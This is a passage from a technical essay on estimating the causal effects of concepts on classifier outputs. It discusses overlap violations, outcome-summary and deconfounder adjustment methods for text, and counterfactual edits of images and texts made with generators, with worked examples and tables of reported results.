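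Correlation between features loosens the bound. For the average difference to stay away from zero as features are added, nearly all of the variation has to lie in a few underlying dimensions. The components of the vectors inside language models are strongly correlated, so 0.04 is too strict for them, but the correlation isn't guaranteed to be strong enough to keep the average difference away from zero.

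The same paper gives a bound that is easier to apply. Under strict overlap, no method can predict the treatment from the other features with accuracy above 1 − η. In the original car example, bicycles predict cars with 90% accuracy, which matches propensity scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If a model can tell polite emails from impolite ones with 99% accuracy using only the features in W, strict overlap cannot hold with any η above 0.01.

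A common remedy is *trimming*, or discarding units with extreme propensity scores. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of units left after trimming to scores between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − accuracy)/η. With 99% accuracy and η = 0.1, the auditor keeps at most 10% of the emails. The auditor then estimates the effect of politeness only on these unusual emails, whose politeness is hard to guess from everything else in them. Unless the effect is the same for every email, this is a different quantity from the average effect over all emails.

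These results count against Lin and colleagues' defence of overlap in text. They consider the condition reasonable because no numerical representation of a text is exhaustive, so the representation of the remaining text cannot determine the concept. But a representation can omit a great deal and still contain thousands of weak indicators of politeness. They do acknowledge a trade-off, since a high-dimensional representation predicts the outcome well, which they call fidelity, but is more likely to contain values that occur almost only with the concept or almost only without it.

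The effect can still be identified without overlap in the features if the outcome depends on them only through a simple summary. Suppose two kinds of photo would get the same scores as each other when both have a car and when neither does. The auditor can then pool them, even if cars are common in one kind and rare in the other. D'Amour and colleagues call such a summary a *prognostic score* and show that requiring overlap in the summary is never stricter than requiring it in the features.

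### Reducing a text to two predicted outcomes

Gui and Veitch build on this idea to measure how a property of a text affects its readers. Their running question is whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. In the notation used here, a writer has a concept value C in mind, such as politeness, along with other properties Z, such as the topic. They divide the resulting text X into three parts:

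- X_C depends only on the concept. In a polite email it might be the word "please".
- X_Z depends only on the other properties, such as an account number in a billing complaint.
- X_CZ depends on both, such as an apology for raising the same billing problem again.

The full text reveals whether the email is polite, but X_Z and X_CZ alone may not, so leaving out X_C can restore overlap. *Mitigating Overlap Violations in Causal Inference with Text Data*, an earlier workshop abstract by the same researchers, tried to do this directly by training a language model to store outcome-relevant and purely treatment-related information in separate parts of its representation. The later method does not need to find X_C, X_Z and X_CZ.

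Their target is a controlled direct effect:

CDE = E[ E[Y | X_CZ, X_Z, do(C = 1)] − E[Y | X_CZ, X_Z, do(C = 0)] ]

where the outer average runs over texts that have the concept. It is the effect of politeness on polite emails with X_Z and X_CZ held as they are. If politeness leads a writer to add an apology, the apology's effect does not count, just as the choice of department did not count when researchers held it fixed in the Berkeley admissions study. Gui and Veitch acknowledge that other definitions of the effect are possible and chose this one because analysts can identify it.

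Their Theorem 1 identifies the CDE under three conditions:

- The causal structure is as described. In particular, X_C affects the outcome only by showing the reader that the text has the concept.
- Overlap holds for the remaining parts: 0 < P(C = 1 | X_CZ, X_Z) < 1.
- Intention equals perception, so readers always recognise the concept value that the writer intended.

Let Q(c, x) be the expected outcome for text x when the reader perceives concept value c. Under these conditions, an analyst can adjust for just two numbers per text:

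S(x) = (Q(0, x), Q(1, x))

Because X_C matters only through the perceived concept, Q(c, x) depends on the text only through X_CZ and X_Z, and so does S(x). Texts with the same S may differ in X_CZ and X_Z, but each combination of the two has a propensity score strictly between 0 and 1. The propensity score given S is an average of these scores, so it is also strictly between 0 and 1. Since S contains everything about the remaining text that affects the expected outcome, comparing polite and rude emails with the same S gives the effect.

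In an invented example, the outcome is the probability that a company replies within a day, and only the email's topic matters besides politeness.

| Topic | Share of emails | Polite | Reply rate if rude | Reply rate if polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.50 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| product question | 0.25 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| delivery | 0.25 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Politeness raises the reply rate by 0.10 for every topic, but polite emails get a reply 48% of the time and rude ones 53%, because most polite emails ask for refunds and refund emails get fewer replies. S(x), the pair of reply rates for the rude and polite versions of an email, is (0.30, 0.40) for refund emails and (0.60, 0.70) for the other two topics. Given the whole text, the propensity score is 0 or 1 for each email, so there are no polite and rude emails with the same text to compare. Given S, it is 0.8 for refund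 emails and 0.3 for the others, so both polite and rude emails occur at each value of S, and comparing them there gives the effect of 0.10.

### Estimating the summary

An analyst has to learn Q. Gui and Veitch train DistilBERT, a small language model, with one output that predicts the outcome for texts with the concept and another for texts without it, because a model with a single output could ignore the concept label, since the text already reveals it. They also train a third output to predict the concept, which they expect will stop the model from losing information in X_CZ that it needs for the adjustment. They discard this third output after training.

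They then estimate the propensity score ĝ from the two predicted outcomes alone and combine everything in a doubly robust estimator:

CDE estimate = (1/n₁) · [ Σ (Y − Q̂(0, x)) over texts with C = 1 − Σ (Y − Q̂(0, x)) · ĝ/(1 − ĝ) over texts with C = 0 ]

where n₁ is the number of texts with the concept. The first sum compares each polite email's outcome with the prediction for a rude version, and the second uses the actual rude emails to correct errors in that prediction.

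The correction matters because a language model's error in predicting outcomes shrinks slowly as the number of texts, n, grows. An estimator that uses only the predicted outcomes gives valid confidence intervals only if this error shrinks faster than 1/√n. With the correction, faster than 1/n^¼ is enough. For 10,000 texts, ignoring constants, this raises the allowable error from about 0.01 to about 0.1.

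Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The concept was a five-star rating, as opposed to one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They generated the outcomes themselves, with a true effect of either 1 or 0. Comparing the two rating groups without adjustment overstated the effect by about 1.07 with weaker confounding and 2.14 with stronger confounding. The table shows averages over 100 simulations. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

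| Noise | True effect | Confounding | Bias, predicted outcomes only | Bias, full method | Coverage, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1 | weaker | 0.100 | 0.069 | 57% |
| low | 1 | stronger | 0.376 | 0.059 | 84% |
| low | 0 | weaker | 0.076 | 0.114 | 57% |
| low | 0 | stronger | 0.326 | 0.074 | 79% |
| high | 1 | weaker | 0.563 | 0.088 | 87% |
| high | 1 | stronger | 0.548 | 0.049 | 80% |
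| high | 0 | weaker | 0.502 | 0.002 | 77% |
| high | 0 | stronger | 0.498 | 0.089 | 81% |

The full method had a smaller bias in seven of the eight settings. The intervals based only on predicted outcomes contained the true value 2% of the time in one setting and 0% in the rest. The full method's coverage never reached 95% either. Gui and Veitch attribute this to errors in the predicted outcomes. When they kept only the 50 simulations with the most accurate predictions, coverage rose to almost 95% in the best cases.

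Their results also depend heavily on how the analyst estimates the propensity score. In theory, even a simple nearest-neighbour method works well enough with enough data, but in these simulations it gave biases between 0.14 and 0.37 and coverage between 0% and 39%. Plain logistic regression did about as well as their preferred method. An analyst with real data would not know which of these results to believe.

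They also applied the method to complaints sent to a US consumer finance regulator, where the outcome was whether the complaint got a response within 15 days. Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response in that time. After adjustment, they were 20 points more likely (95% confidence interval 17 to 23). Gui and Veitch note that the adjusted result matches intuition, but nothing else confirms it, and the simulations suggest that the interval is too narrow.

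### Imai and Nakamura's deconfounder

Imai and Nakamura take their representation of the text from a language model instead of learning one from scratch. The model writes each text, or repeats an existing one word for word, and they record its internal representation R as it does. If the model always picks its most likely next word, R determines the text exactly, so it contains everything in the text that could affect a reader. R also determines the concept, so adjusting for R itself would violate overlap.

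Their solution starts from separability, the condition that the concept and the confounding features U can change independently of each other. By Lemma 1, separability implies overlap, meaning that P(C = c | U = u) > 0 for both concept values and every u. If some value u never occurred together with concept value c, knowing U = u would determine the concept, which would contradict separability.

The lemma therefore needs a strong form of separability, in which no value of U determines the concept. Suppose cars appear in every bicycle photo and in half of the others. Whether a photo has a bicycle doesn't always determine whether it has a car, but overlap fails for the bicycle photos because all of them have cars. Separability also has to hold among the inputs that can occur in the data. An editor could remove the car from a bicycle photo, but the edited photo would not be part of the collection.

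Their Theorem 1 concerns a *deconfounder*, a function d(R) of the representation such that

Y ⊥ R | C, d(R)

(They write it as f, which here denotes the classifier.) Once we know the concept value and the deconfounder, the rest of the representation carries no further information about the reader's response. The theorem assumes that readers receive texts at random, that the text alone determines C and U, that separability holds and that the language model's output is deterministic. A deconfounder then exists, since U is one, and adjusting for any deconfounder that is itself separable from the concept identifies the average effect:

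average effect = E[ E[Y | C = 1, d(R)] − E[Y | C = 0, d(R)] ]

with the outer average over all texts.

To estimate it, they train a neural network that compresses R into a deconfounder and predicts the reader's response from it, with separate outputs for texts with and without the concept. After training, they estimate the propensity score from the deconfounder on separate data and combine it with the predicted responses in a doubly robust formula.

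Imai and Nakamura disagree with Gui and Veitch mainly about the order of these steps. Gui and Veitch's network learns to predict the outcome and the concept together. Imai and Nakamura argue that a representation trained to predict the concept will retain whatever predicts it. In the ideal case, the propensity score given that representation equals the propensity score given the whole text, which is 0 or 1. Training the network to predict the concept, which was meant to preserve information about confounders, would therefore bring back the overlap violation.

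The objection applies only partly. Gui and Veitch compute the propensity score from the two predicted outcomes rather than from the representation, and under their assumptions those two numbers cannot determine the concept. But both predictions come from a representation that encodes the concept, so in practice it can be possible to infer the concept from them.

Imai and Nakamura compared the methods on 4,000 biographies that Llama 3 wrote about fictional politicians. In the first scenario, the concept was a military background, which they coded from the words "military", "veteran" and "army", and the confounders were a topic combining politics and education and the positivity of the text. In the second, they violated separability by making the concept and the main confounder overlapping topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator". They generated the outcomes so that the true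 effect was between 10 and 20. The table gives the bias over 200 simulations, with coverage in brackets.

| Separability | Confounding | No adjustment | Two-number summary | Deconfounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | weak | 3.61 (0%) | 0.58 (93%) | −0.33 (94%) |
| holds | moderate | 7.95 (0%) | 2.09 (92%) | −1.07 (95%) |
| holds | strong | 86.0 (0%) | 208 (26%) | −14.6 (88%) |
| violated | weak | 2.20 (3%) | 6.18 (5%) | 3.23 (0%) |
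| violated | moderate | 4.39 (0%) | 12.1 (6%) | 6.70 (0%) |
| violated | strong | 44.0 (0%) | 207 (26%) | 76.3 (0%) |

The deconfounder did well when separability held and confounding was weak or moderate. Its coverage stayed near 95% as the number of biographies varied from 1,000 to 4,000. Repeating existing texts gave more precise estimates than using the representations from the original writing. Under strong confounding, the deconfounder's bias was about as large as the effect, and its coverage stayed high only because the intervals were more than 100 points wide.

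When separability failed, both adjusted estimates were further from the truth than the unadjusted one. Extreme propensity scores gave some warning of this, and the section on checking the assumptions discusses how far to trust such warnings.

The comparison probably favours the deconfounder somewhat. Imai and Nakamura tuned their network's architecture on the weak-confounding setting, but for the two-number summary they tuned only the learning rate and kept the default weights in its training objective. All the simulations used the same biographies and redrew only the random noise in the outcomes, so the results give little evidence about other kinds of text.

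They then used real responses from an experiment by the political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer, in which people read candidates' biographies and rated the candidates from 0 to 100. Only 362 of the 5,291 observations involved a biography with a military background. With the deconfounder, a military background raised the rating by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Using predicted outcomes alone gave an estimate of −4.3 points, and using the two-number summary gave +45.7. All 5,291 propensity scores used for the +45.7 estimate were below 0.01 or above 0.99, so it rests on almost no real comparisons. The true effect is unknown, but a 46-point increase on a 100-point scale is hard to believe.

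### When the outcome is a classifier's score

Both methods are designed for human readers, and neither paper covers the case where a classifier replaces them. The argument below extends the methods' conditions to that case and is not a result from either paper.

The scam classifier in an earlier example scored the email "Kindly send the invoice by Friday" at 0.55. The classifier is deterministic, so Q(1, x) is exactly 0.55 for this email. Q(0, x) would be the expected score of the same email given that it is not polite. But the email contains "kindly", which makes it polite by the auditor's definition, so Q(0, x) conditions on an event that cannot happen. For a single fixed text, neither the data nor access to the classifier can determine its value.

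The causal assumptions substitute other emails, impolite ones that share the remaining features, such as "Send the invoice by Friday", which scored 0.30. This requires that the collection contain such emails and that the classifier respond only to whether an email is polite, not to how the politeness is worded. The second requirement is treatment-variation irrelevance, which this classifier violates.

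If the auditor counts "kindly" as a confounding feature instead of a wording of politeness, overlap fails for every email that contains it, because "kindly" appears only in polite emails. One condition or the other therefore fails however the auditor classifies the word. The same is true of any wording that expresses the concept and also affects the score on its own.

A more accurate outcome model can make this worse. Suppose that polite writers use the three polite wordings from the earlier example in the proportions given there (80%, 18% and 2%), and that the emails otherwise match. The best available prediction of the impolite email's polite score is the average over the wordings, 0.29, so its S is (0.30, 0.29). A model that fits the classifier's scores exactly gives the polite emails S values of (0.30, 0.30), (0.30, 0.22) and (0.30, 0.55). None of these matches the impolite email, so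 S now determines the concept and overlap fails. A cruder model that can't tell the wordings apart would predict 0.29 for all of them and return the weighted average effect, about −0.01. That average is a legitimate answer under those weights, but the auditor would get it only because the model couldn't distinguish the wordings.

The theorems behind the confidence intervals, as stated, also do not cover deterministic classifiers. Both papers assume that the outcome still varies once the text is known, as it does when different people read the same biography, but a deterministic classifier always returns the same score for the same text. The intervals may still be usable, since the estimate varies with the sample of texts.

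The deconfounder can also remove the effect being estimated. Suppose the network learns the classifier's score and uses it as d(R). The score is then fully predictable from d(R), so the condition Y ⊥ R | C, d(R) holds and the prediction error is as small as it can be. But the effect is estimated by comparing polite and impolite emails with the same d(R), which now have the same score, so the estimate is zero for every classifier. Imai and Nakamura exclude this solution in theory by requiring the deconfounder to be separable from the concept, but their training objective has no term that enforces this. The problem would not necessarily produce extreme propensity scores either, because in a large collection most classifier scores occur both with and without the concept.

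A similar solution exists for human readers, with each text's average rating in place of the score. This one is probably harder for a network to find, because each rating is noisy. In the biography simulations with weak or moderate confounding, the estimates were close to the true effect, which was well above zero, so the network evidently did not learn this solution.

Without noise, one matching input is enough if the recorded features completely determine the score, because a second match would get the same score. In the photo collection where only five in 10,000 showed a bicycle without a car, one such photo would be enough, and strict overlap would hardly matter. Real scores also depend on features that nobody recorded, such as blur, so the auditor still needs enough matches for their effects to average out.

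An auditor can create the missing input and score it, which neither method does. In the collection where cars and bicycles always appear together, a bicycle photo with its car edited out would score 0.90, so the car adds 0.05 to that photo's score, provided the edit changed nothing else.

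## What generated counterfactual inputs can identify

An auditor who can edit photos seems to need none of the conditions in the last few sections. The auditor generates a version of each photo with the concept changed, runs the classifier on both versions and subtracts one output from the other. This compares each photo only with its own edited version, so there are no confounders to adjust for and no matching photos to find.

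With generated counterfactual inputs, the conditions become assumptions about the *generator*, the image model, language model or person that produces the edited input. Instead of ignorability, the auditor assumes that the generator changes the concept without changing the features that usually accompany it. Instead of overlap, the auditor assumes that the generator can produce combinations that were rare or absent in the data it learned from. The generator also determines which car appears in the edited input, so it sets the weights over realizations of the concept.

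Suppose an image model has learned that cars and bicycles go together. When used to remove the car from photos that show both, it also removes the bicycle in one photo out of ten. For the classifier in the first worked example, the score falls by 0.05 in nine of the photos and by 0.85 in the tenth. The average fall is 0.13, although the true effect of the car is 0.05.

Let X̂(c) be the generator's version of an input with the concept set to c. The estimate E[f(X̂(1))] − E[f(X̂(0))] equals the CaCE under a process g if, for both values of c, f has the same mean on X̂(c) as on the inputs that g would produce under do(C = c). The auditor cannot check this condition because they have no inputs from g under the intervention.

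### Photos and labels do not determine the edited photo

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, study what we can learn from labelled photos about how a given photo would have looked with one feature changed. They model how the photos are generated with an *augmented structural causal model*. In this model, structural equations first generate the labelled features V, such as age, gender and hair colour. A further function then turns these features and some hidden variables into an image I.

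In the model of Goyal and colleagues, the noise used to generate the image is independent of the concepts. Pan and Bareinboim allow the hidden variables to be correlated with the labelled features, and one feature to cause another. They also assume that every labelled feature can be read from the image without error, so their results do not cover mislabelling.

The target of counterfactual image generation is the joint distribution P(I, I_x′), where I is an original image and I_x′ is the image that the same hidden variables would have produced under the intervention do(X = x′). Editing a particular photo i means drawing from P(I_x′ | I = i).

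By their Corollary 3.1, such a distribution is "almost never" uniquely computable from photos and labels, even an unlimited number of them. "Almost never" is a technical term meaning that the exceptions make up a negligible share of all possible models.

In their example, 40% of the old people in a collection of portraits have grey hair, as do 20% of the young people. (Pan and Bareinboim swap the codes for old and young in places, but their calculations use these figures.) An editor wants to make a young man without grey hair look older. Three models of hair colour fit the collection equally well:

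| Model of hair colour | Chance that this man's hair turns grey | Change in the share of grey-haired people if everyone were old instead of young |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors decide whether a person is grey when young and when old | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Anyone grey when young is also grey when old, and a quarter of the others turn grey | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| A hidden factor influences both age and hair colour, and age itself has no effect on hair | 0 | 0 |

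An image generator that reproduced the collection perfectly could have learned any of these models. In each case it would produce realistic photos of older men, and no one could tell from the photos if their hair was wrong.

### The causal graph gives a range

Suppose the auditor also knows the causal graph, which has an arrow from age to hair colour and no hidden common cause of the two. This rules out the last model in the table but leaves the other two, which give 0.40 and 0.25. More generally, photos, labels and the graph together do not identify an image counterfactual distribution (Theorem 3.4).

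One reason is that each photo shows a person at only one age. Suppose 20 of 100 young men have grey hair, and 40 of the 100 would have it if they were old. If the original 20 stayed grey, then 20 of the other 80 turned grey, which is 25%. If none of the original 20 stayed grey, then 40 of the other 80 turned grey, which is 50%. The data are consistent with any figure from 25% to 50%.

If the auditor assumed that nobody's grey hair regains its colour with age, the answer would be exactly 25%. The model that Pan and Bareinboim treat as the truth gives 40% and breaks this assumption, since 12 of its 20 grey-haired young men would not have had grey hair if they had been old.

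Unlabelled features are the other obstacle. Suppose that half of all people smile in their portraits, whatever their age. In one model, making a person older doesn't affect whether they smile. In another, it always makes smiling people stop smiling and unsmiling people start. No collection of photos can distinguish these models, because half of old people and half of young people smile in both.

Pan and Bareinboim therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. The user chooses a *care set*, the labelled features whose behaviour matters. An estimate is *counterfactually consistent* for this set if the generator reproduces the observed data and its probabilities for the features in the set lie within the tightest bounds that the data and the graph imply. By Theorem 4.6, any generator that fits the observed distribution exactly and respects the graph gives counterfactually consistent estimates.

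The strength of this guarantee depends on which features are in the care set. If the set contains only gender and age, the upper and lower bounds are equal, and the young man must still be a man in every edited photo. If hair colour is added, the bounds allow his hair to turn grey in 25% to 50% of edits, so a generator that did this 30% of the time would pass, although the true figure is 40%. The guarantee does not cover smiles or any other unlabelled feature.

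One test of a network built on this principle used handwritten digits, coloured red or green, some with a blue bar across the top. In one simulated process, larger digits tend to be red because of a hidden common cause, and a larger digit makes the bar less likely. If an editor changes a red 3 with a bar into a 6, the digit should stay red, and the bar should disappear with a probability of at least 0.66.

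Their network stayed within the bounds in all four runs, while the three other methods did not. A conditional autoencoder often changed the colour along with the digit, because the two were correlated in its training data. A method that treats the features as independent kept the colour but also kept the bar. It gave the correct result when the task was to remove the bar from a green 1, which should change nothing else.

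Keeping everything else the same is an error only if the auditor wants the total effect. An edit that makes the man older but leaves his hair unchanged gives a probability of 0, which Pan and Bareinboim count as a failure because it lies outside the bounds. But 0 is the right answer for the isolated effect of age, with hair colour held fixed.

### A population average requires less

Each of the two means in a CaCE depends only on its own distribution of images, one under do(C = 1) and the other under do(C = 0), so the auditor does not need to know which image in one distribution corresponds to which in the other. Pan and Bareinboim's results concern that correspondence, and averaging removes some of the ambiguity.

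The classifier in an earlier example scores portraits for the label "retired", adding 0.15 for an old face and 0.30 for grey hair. With the hair figures in the table, the average total effect of age over the population is 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.21 under both models that agree with the graph. The effect for young men without grey hair is 0.27 under one model and 0.225 under the other, and the bounds are 0.225 and 0.30. An auditor who knows the graph can therefore report the average without knowing what would happen to any single face. The two models of smiling also give the same average for any classifier, since half the people at each age smile.

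The graph is still necessary, because photos and labels alone cannot rule out the model in which age has no effect on hair. Under that model, the total effect is 0.15.

Knowing how the labelled features affect one another may also not be enough, because an unlabelled feature may share a hidden cause with the concept. Suppose that 60% of the old people in the collection and 30% of the young people wear glasses, that glasses are unlabelled, and that the classifier adds 0.10 for them. The total effect of age includes another 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 if age causes the difference, but not if the difference arose because the photographer recruited older sitters at an optician's. Pan and Bareinboim's graph for the portraits allows age and the image to share hidden causes, so it is compatible with both explanations. This is the same problem as with the unlabelled streets, and a generator trained on the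 collection has it too.

Answering some questions requires the counterfactual pairs, because the average effect over everyone is not enough. An applicant who asks why a classifier rejected their CV wants the effect for one input. An auditor may want the effect within a group defined by a consequence of the concept, such as people without grey hair when the concept is age.

### Learned image generators in 2019

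Goyal and colleagues tested whether a learned generator could recover effects they knew from direct intervention. Their generator was weak by today's standards, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. But the experiments still show how two uses of the same generator can give different estimates.

They used a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder builds an image from a code, a class label and a concept label. They used it to estimate effects in two ways:

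- The decoder-only estimate draws a random code, decodes it once with the concept and once without it, and takes the difference between the classifier's scores on the two images.
- The encoder-based estimate starts from a real image, infers its code, decodes that code with the concept flipped, and takes the difference between the scores of the real image and the decoded one.

They applied both to the coloured bars and to three other datasets. The first had handwritten digits, with colour as the concept and the digit as the class. The second had photos of bathrooms and showers, each with one cut-out object pasted at a fixed size and position. They chose these two classes for being easy to confuse, because with more distinct scenes the classifier learned to ignore the object, and the object's true effect was zero. The third had celebrity faces, with blonde hair as the concept and gender as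 the class.

The table gives some of their results. The reference effect is exact for the bars and the pasted objects. Nobody knows the true effect for the faces, so Goyal and colleagues used photos edited by StarGAN, another image generator, as a stand-in.

| Images and concept | Concept's share in each class | Reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder-based | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
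| bars, red | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| bars, red | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| bars, red | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| rooms, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| rooms, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| rooms, pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| faces, blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
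| faces, blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

On the digits, both estimates were within 0.005 of the true effect in all seven settings, while ConExp was 1.6 to 2.1 times too large. Generator quality mattered there too. An autoencoder with convolutional layers, which suit images, gave estimates 8% to 49% closer to the true effect than a simpler one did.

The decoder-only estimate did well wherever the true effect is known, as expected. Because the random code is independent of the concept and the class label, if the decoder has learned the data perfectly, averaging the scores over random codes for a given concept value and class label gives the mean score of real images with that value and label. Subtracting these means between concept values within each class, then averaging over the classes, is the adjustment formula with the class label as W. An auditor could have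 computed this from the real images without a generator.

The result was the causal effect because Goyal and colleagues had made the class label the only confounder in the bars, digits and rooms. In the face photos, make-up or hair length might be correlated with blonde hair even among women. The decoder would then add these features along with the blonde hair, and the estimate would include their effects. A generator may still help when few real images have a given combination, such as red vertical bars, but it has to extrapolate from very little data.

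The encoder-based estimate is meant for auditors who care about particular images, such as those the classifier gets wrong. In one photo of a person in glasses, the score for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the autoencoder removed the glasses. In that classifier's training data, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Averaged over many images, however, the encoder-based estimate fell to about half the true effect in the 99% / 1% settings for bars and rooms.

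Goyal and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, but it may arise because the encoder-based estimate compares a real image with a generated one. Anything else the autoencoder changes, such as sharpness or fine detail, then counts towards the effect. The decoder-only estimate compares two generated images, so flaws common to both largely cancel.

This cannot be the whole explanation for the bars. In the 99% / 1% setting, the ConExp of 1.00 means that real red images score about 1 for "horizontal" and real green images about 0. Almost all the red bars are horizontal and almost all the green ones vertical. If a is the mean score of the generated green horizontal bars and b that of the generated red vertical bars, the encoder-based estimate is about (1 − a + b)/2. An estimate of 0.30 requires b − a = −0.40. If the decoder-only method's generated images scored the same way and both orientations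 were weighted equally, its estimate could not exceed (1 − 0.40)/2 = 0.30, but it was 0.59.

The two methods must therefore have produced different images, and the methods differ only in where the codes come from. A code the encoder infers from a red bar may retain some trace of red, so flipping the label may not turn the bar fully green. This is a guess, because Goyal and colleagues did not report what the decoded bars looked like. The agreement on faces is also weak evidence for the encoder-based estimate, since the StarGAN figures compare real photos with generated ones in the same way.

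### Where counterfactual texts come from

Research on language classifiers has relied on several sources of edited text. In *CEBaB*, Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to edit restaurant reviews. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, told a language model to change one concept and keep the confounding concepts as they were. Reber and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, also used a language model but had it rewrite each text twice. In *LIBERTy*, Toker and colleagues generated the texts themselves from a causal model that they had specified. Each source guarantees something and leaves something else to be assumed:

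| Source | True by construction | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| human edits (Abraham and colleagues) | a person tried to change one aspect of the review and keep the rest | the person succeeded, and a real diner would have written something similar |
| language-model edits (Gat and colleagues) | the prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to keep | the model obeys the prompt, and the list of confounders is complete |
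| rewrites of rewrites (Reber and colleagues) | both texts in each comparison come from the same language model | rewriting has the same side effects in both directions |
| texts from a specified causal model (Toker and colleagues) | the counterfactual text is exactly what the specified process would produce | that process resembles the one behind the texts of interest |

For the human edits, Abraham and colleagues checked part of what the table lists as assumed. Five crowdworkers labelled each text for food, service, ambiance and noise. In 99% of the edits, at least three of the five gave the edited aspect the label the editor intended. Pairs of texts that differ only in one aspect's label serve as counterfactuals. The labels don't capture other changes, such as in length or tone, and many edits were extensive. On a scale where 0 means identical texts, the distances between originals and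 edits cluster around 0.28 and 0.77.

An auditor can use these pairs to compare a model's ratings with people's. Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and the ratings of BERT, a fine-tuned language model, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 for people and 1.42 for the model. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but service seems to affect the model's ratings more than people's.

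The human edits hold the rest of the review fixed, which a diner might not have done. In one example, a review praises the lobster and the decor and complains about a rude waiter. To make the food bad, the editor writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Someone who had really eaten a terrible lobster might never have mentioned the decor. Comparing the two reviews therefore measures the isolated effect of the change in food. The effect of serving bad lobster on the reviews a restaurant receives could be larger or smaller.

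### Two benchmarks that disagree

Gat and colleagues found that language-model edits predicted the effects in CEBaB better than matching did. Matching uses an existing text as the counterfactual, chosen because it has the target concept value and is otherwise similar. Toker and colleagues found the opposite in LIBERTy, where the average error was 0.55 for language-model edits and 0.34 for the best matching method (0 is perfect). They also measured how often each method correctly predicts which of two concept changes has the larger effect. The edits scored 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected from random guesses, and the matching method scored 0.74.

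Toker and colleagues think the edits did well on CEBaB because the benchmark favors edits that resemble human ones. Its reference texts are crowdworkers' edits of short reviews, and a language model asked to make a small change to such a review does so in much the same way. The benchmark would not reveal an error that people and language models share.

The reference texts in LIBERTy come from rerunning the specified process with one concept changed. Equations set the concept values, and GPT-4o writes the text from those values, a *persona* (invented facts about the author) and a *template* (a structure taken from real texts or written for the purpose). The persona, the template and the noise in the equations stay the same in the counterfactual. Toker and colleagues also turn off random sampling, since otherwise GPT-4o would often write a completely different story the second time.

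One example is an interview with a male nurse in a psychiatric department. When the nurse's gender is changed to female, the equations also move her to intensive care. In the new text, the interviewer also no longer greets the nurse by name, and when asked how things are going, the nurse now talks about how intense the ICU can be. All of these changes belong to the counterfactual by definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the text. Part of the measured effect of gender may therefore come from wording changes that GPT-4o made for no causal reason, if the classifier responds to them.

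A language model given only the original interview to edit cannot infer that, in this invented hospital, women with this nurse's background work in intensive care. The matching method has an advantage because it draws its counterfactuals from other texts produced by the same process. LIBERTy therefore shows that language-model edits are a poor guide to total effects when the editing model has no data from the process that generated the texts. It is weaker evidence about isolated effects, because estimating them does not require predicting what else would have changed.

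Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on their CV dataset. They describe the best one as the prompt that tells the editor to keep confounders fixed and let the concept's consequences vary, which is the appropriate instruction for a total effect. However, in their own table this prompt has an average error of 0.57, while the prompt that tells the editor to keep everything else fixed has an error of 0.54. The difference is small, but there is no sign that letting the editor change the consequences helped.

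Texts generated by a specified process can also fail to express the concept. Human annotators found 94% of the intended concept values on average in a sample of the texts, but only 85% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive concepts more heavily. If a CV never reveals the applicant's race, changing race in the equations cannot affect the score through a mention of it. A measured effect may then be small because the writing model left race out, rather than because the classifier is fair.

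### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to change one concept in a text tends to change other things too, such as correcting spelling, making the style more uniform or lengthening the text. If the classifier responds to these other changes, comparing an original with its rewrite mixes their effect with the concept's effect, as the comparison of real and decoded images did.

Reber and colleagues correct for this by comparing two rewritten texts. Suppose a classifier scores emails for professionalism, and politeness adds 0.10 to the score. The emails contain typing errors, which the language model always corrects, and this adds 0.06. A polite email then has these three versions:

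| Version | Polite | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | yes | yes | 0.60 |
| rewrite, told to make it impolite | no | no | 0.56 |
| rewrite of the rewrite, told to make it polite again | yes | no | 0.66 |

The original scores only 0.04 more than the first rewrite, so comparing the two understates the effect of politeness. For an impolite email, the same comparison would give 0.16, which overstates it. The second rewrite, made from the first, scores 0.10 more than the first. This is the true effect, because neither rewrite has typing errors.

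The correction depends on the side effects being the same in both directions. If the model shortens an email when making it impolite and does not restore the length when rewriting it back, both rewrites are short and the correction still works. If it adds a warm closing line whenever it makes an email polite, only one of the two texts has that line, and the estimate includes its effect. The auditor has to decide whether the line is a way of being polite or a separate feature. The estimate is also specific to emails without typing errors, and politeness might matter more or less in emails that have them.

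Reber and colleagues applied the method to *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. They used four public datasets and published random samples of the originals with both rewrites, so readers can look for side effects themselves.

### Checking edits for side effects

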